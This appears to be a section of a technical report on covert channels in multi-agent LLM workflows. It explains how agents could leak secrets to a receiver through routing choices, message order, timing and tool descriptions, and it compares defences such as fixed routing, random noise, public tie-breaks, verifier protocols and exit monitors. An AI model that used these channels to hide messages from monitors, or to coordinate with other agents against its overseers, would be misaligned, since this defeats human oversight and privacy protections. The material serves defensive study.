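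Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*, give a precise rule for a related problem. An agent may share certain facts and has several acceptable forms of message for them. The choice of form may depend only on public information and on random numbers drawn before the agent reads any private data. Applied to a routing decision R, with a secret S and public information T about the task, the rule is

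P(R | S, T) = P(R | T)

Someone who knows the secret then can't predict the next speaker any better than someone who knows only the public task.

A selector that tries to reveal as little as possible can still leak a secret if it uses that secret to choose messages. In one experiment, a selector that knew the secret picked the least revealing of several possible messages in each case. An attacker who had to identify one of four secrets was right 26% of the time before seeing the message and 49% of the time afterwards. When the message's form depended only on the public request, seeing the message gave the attacker no advantage. In a separate test, messages in such forms met the receiver's requirements in all 100 tasks.

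A clinic could make the same mistake by sending patients to a neutrally named agent only when their diagnosis is sensitive. Anyone who saw the name would learn that the diagnosis was sensitive, so the clinic would have to use that name for every patient. The experiment didn't test routing itself, because in the controlled tasks all four secrets in a field of work shared the same public route.

Tool providers influence routing through the descriptions they write, so these descriptions need a separate defence. A developer can review each description, store the approved text and ignore later changes by the provider. In OpenAI's SDK, the developer can also replace the name and description of each handoff tool, so the model chooses based on the developer's wording. Reviewers can remove exaggerated claims and suspicious conditions, but a useful description must still make the choice of tool depend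 on the case at hand.

### Taking away the view

A framework can replace speakers' names with neutral labels or leave them out of what the agents receive. In debates between models, accuracy has dropped little as a result. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compared debates with and without the agents' identities, and accuracy stayed largely the same on four benchmarks. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) replaced role labels with neutral ones in debates about data cleaning, using Claude 4 Sonnet on 50 tasks. The agents got 89.8% of table cells right with neutral labels and 91.5% with role labels. The difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that neutral labels lower accuracy by nearly eight points.

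Names probably matter more in a team of specialists, where they show which agent to trust on which subject. *When Identity Skews Debate* examined five cases in which an agent abandoned a correct answer only when the debate was anonymous. In four of them, the agent had given all its peers' answers equal weight and settled on a wrong one.

Neutral labels hide little if the messages still show who is speaking, as with the renamed fact-checker. For stronger protection, the developer can also remove the routing history and give each agent only its own subtask, as is often done in delegation. The agent then can't follow the discussion, so whoever writes the subtask has to include everything the agent needs.

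Even then, an agent can detect when it is called, and that timing can carry up to 1 bit per turn. Hiding it would mean calling every agent at every turn and discarding the unneeded work. With five agents, that takes five times as many model calls, and the unnecessary assignments have to look real. Some agents, such as the clinic's reception agent, also need some of the routing information to do their jobs.

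### Adding noise

A developer who can't remove the sender's influence over routing can weaken it by making some choices at random. If the framework replaces a quarter of routing decisions with a uniform random draw among five agents, one draw in five will still pick the agent the sender wanted, so steering fails in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of turns. By the formula for an unreliable selector, the capacity falls from 2.32 to 1.2 bits per turn.

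This assumes that the receiver can't tell which decisions were random. A receiver who can tell ignores those turns and reads the rest without error, so the capacity is 0.75 × 2.32 = 1.74 bits. The receiver might recognise a random decision because it gives work to an obviously unsuitable agent, or because the log marks it.

| Share of decisions replaced | Bits per turn if the receiver can't tell | Bits per turn if it can | Turns that go to an unintended agent |
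|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0% |
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.16 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 64% |

Reducing the channel's capacity to a tenth of a bit would send nearly two thirds of the turns to the wrong agent, whether or not the system was honest, and few systems could still do useful work.

Noise also does little to protect a secret with only two possible values. Suppose a turn for the analyst means "yes", a turn for the editor means "no", and a quarter of decisions are random. The receiver sees the intended name 80% of the time. Another 15% of the time, neither agent is chosen and the receiver has to guess, which it does correctly half the time. It therefore gets the right answer from a single turn 87.5% of the time.

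Metere found a similar limit for messages hidden in images. When a defence scrambled only some of the pixels, the percentage of bits the receiver read correctly was 50% plus half the percentage of pixels left untouched. With half the pixels untouched, it read about 75% of the bits correctly.

If a developer adds noise, the framework should record which decisions were random and show that record only to the auditor. The auditor can then exclude those turns when testing for leaks, while the receiver has to decode the message with them included.

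### Breaking ties in public

Random choice harms routing much less when it decides only between equally good options. Suppose a draft can go to any of three reviewers. The system lists them alphabetically, takes a random number from a source that publishes one at regular intervals, and divides it by three. The remainder determines the reviewer, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The sender can no longer use the choice to convey up to 1.58 bits, and the draft still goes to a suitable reviewer.

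The system has to finalize the list before a sender can see the number. Otherwise, the sender could change the list to get the reviewer it wants.

Tailor's protocol builds such a tie-break into a check on every turn:

1. An agent proposes a turn, made up of a message and several other fields, such as a tool call.
2. A verifier, written as ordinary code, puts all the fields into one standard form.
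3. The verifier checks that the turn follows the current version of the rules, uses the public random number due at that point and continues from the recorded history.
4. It checks that the content uses only approved fields and values, and that a proof connects the message to the permitted input and the random number. The proof can be cryptographic or come from trusted hardware.
5. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the turn and records the reason. The turn never enters the shared conversation.

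The public number prevents an agent from redrawing until it gets the option it wants. With the proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the agent's account of how it produced the message.

In Tailor's strictest tests, a trained decoder did no better than the best blind guess about the hidden information (an advantage of 0.0000). Utility, a combined score for completing the task and following the rules, was at least 0.886 out of 1. With a full proof for every turn, the median turn took 27.53 seconds, so a 25-turn chat would take over eleven minutes. With proofs for only about one turn in six, the other turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds.

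These results come from a single-author preprint, and the strictest tests used synthetic tasks and deterministic components. With small open models, the lowest utility was only 0.434. Tailor also tested an attacker program that adapted its code to the defence, and the attacker's decoder did at most five percentage points better than a blind guess. That small gain is hard to reconcile with the worst-case estimate of leakage in the same tests, which was 2.585 bits, as much as a free choice among six options.

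The proofs may also contribute less than the simple checks, although they take more resources. In Tailor's comparison of simpler defences, the decoder's average advantage was 31.5 points for raw messages and 24.1 points for paraphrased ones. A fixed message format alone reduced it to zero. Tailor still describes proofs as necessary against stronger attackers, but these averages don't show a benefit from them.

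### Who decides what is acceptable

A public tie-break can't decide which options belong on the list. Let V be the list of acceptable options and U the public random number. The routing decision R depends only on these two, and U has no connection with the secret, so

I(S; R, U) ≤ I(S; V)

The receiver can therefore learn only what the list reveals. If the finance agent writes the list, it can include only the legal agent and so control the selection as freely as before. Asking another language model to judge what is acceptable doesn't solve this if that model reads the finance agent's messages, because the finance agent can steer the judge as it steered the selector.

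The list is safer if the developer writes it in advance, naming the suitable agents for each kind of request. The developer can't anticipate everything, so the list will sometimes include an agent that a well-informed selector would have ruled out. A prewritten list also can't help when the task itself requires a revealing choice. For example, if only the oncology agent can assess a tumour, the list has just one name.

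Xu and colleagues leave the same decision to someone else by assuming that a sound policy already determines what an agent may share. Their design guarantees only that the form of the message reveals nothing beyond what that policy allows. How well either design protects information depends on a human judgment that the software can't check.

### Order, timing and rate at the exit

A receiver outside the system may see only its outgoing messages and tool calls. Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, filters this traffic.

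The monitor sorts each batch of images by a code computed from each image's content. Four images can arrive in 24 orders, so their order can carry about 4.6 bits, and sorting removes all of that capacity. This assumes that the sender can't adjust the images to influence their codes. For tool calls, sorting by a registered name that the agent can't change avoids this problem.

Timing channels are harder to remove because every remedy delays messages. A sender can signal by varying the gaps between its messages, and a receiver can signal by varying when it makes its own calls. In Metere's tests, rounding sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the capacity. Releasing messages at a constant pace left none, but each message has to wait for its slot. An empty slot can still be a signal, so the monitor can also send filler messages, though this option is off by default. Metere accepts that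 an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

To limit how fast hidden data can be sent, the monitor gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills over time. It estimates the most hidden bits a message could contain and deducts that number from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so harmless attachments can use up the allowance too.

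A developer could keep a similar account for routing by deducting log₂ M bits for each choice among M acceptable agents. With an allowance of 10 bits per conversation, the system could choose freely among five agents four times before it had to switch to a fixed rotation. This limits how much of an encryption key can leak, but the first choice alone is enough to transmit a yes-or-no answer.

The monitor doesn't control which agent speaks inside the system. Its results also come from a limited test. Metere, who works at the company Enclawed, built both the defence and the hidden signals used to test it, and ran 20 trials for each text signal.

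### The defences compared

The table assumes a free choice among five agents before the defence, unless it gives another starting point.

| Defence | Bits removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 2.32 per turn | Agents speak when they have little to add |
| Workflow fixed before the inputs arrive | 2.32 per turn, minus what its branches reveal | Accuracy 8.5 to 15.1 points lower with two leading models of 2026; far fewer model calls |
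| Graph with two successors per agent | 1.32 per turn | Detours, such as four turns where three would do |
| Standard order for five independent calls | 6.91 per batch | The agent must commit to all five calls at once |
| Selector that sees only the request | 2.32 per turn | No reaction to results or failures |
| Reviewed and fixed descriptions | Not measured | Review of every tool and every change |
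| No names or routing history | At least 1.32 per turn, if the content doesn't reveal the speaker | Agents can't follow the discussion or judge who is an expert |
| Random draw for a quarter of decisions | 1.12 per turn, or 0.58 if the receiver recognises the draws | A fifth of turns go to an unintended agent |
| Public tie-break among M acceptable agents | log₂ M per turn, such as 1.58 for three | Someone must define the list; 27.53 seconds per turn with full proofs |
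| Messages released at a constant pace | All bits in the gaps between messages | Delay for every message |
| Allowance of hidden bits | Everything above the allowance | Delayed or cancelled messages, including harmless ones |
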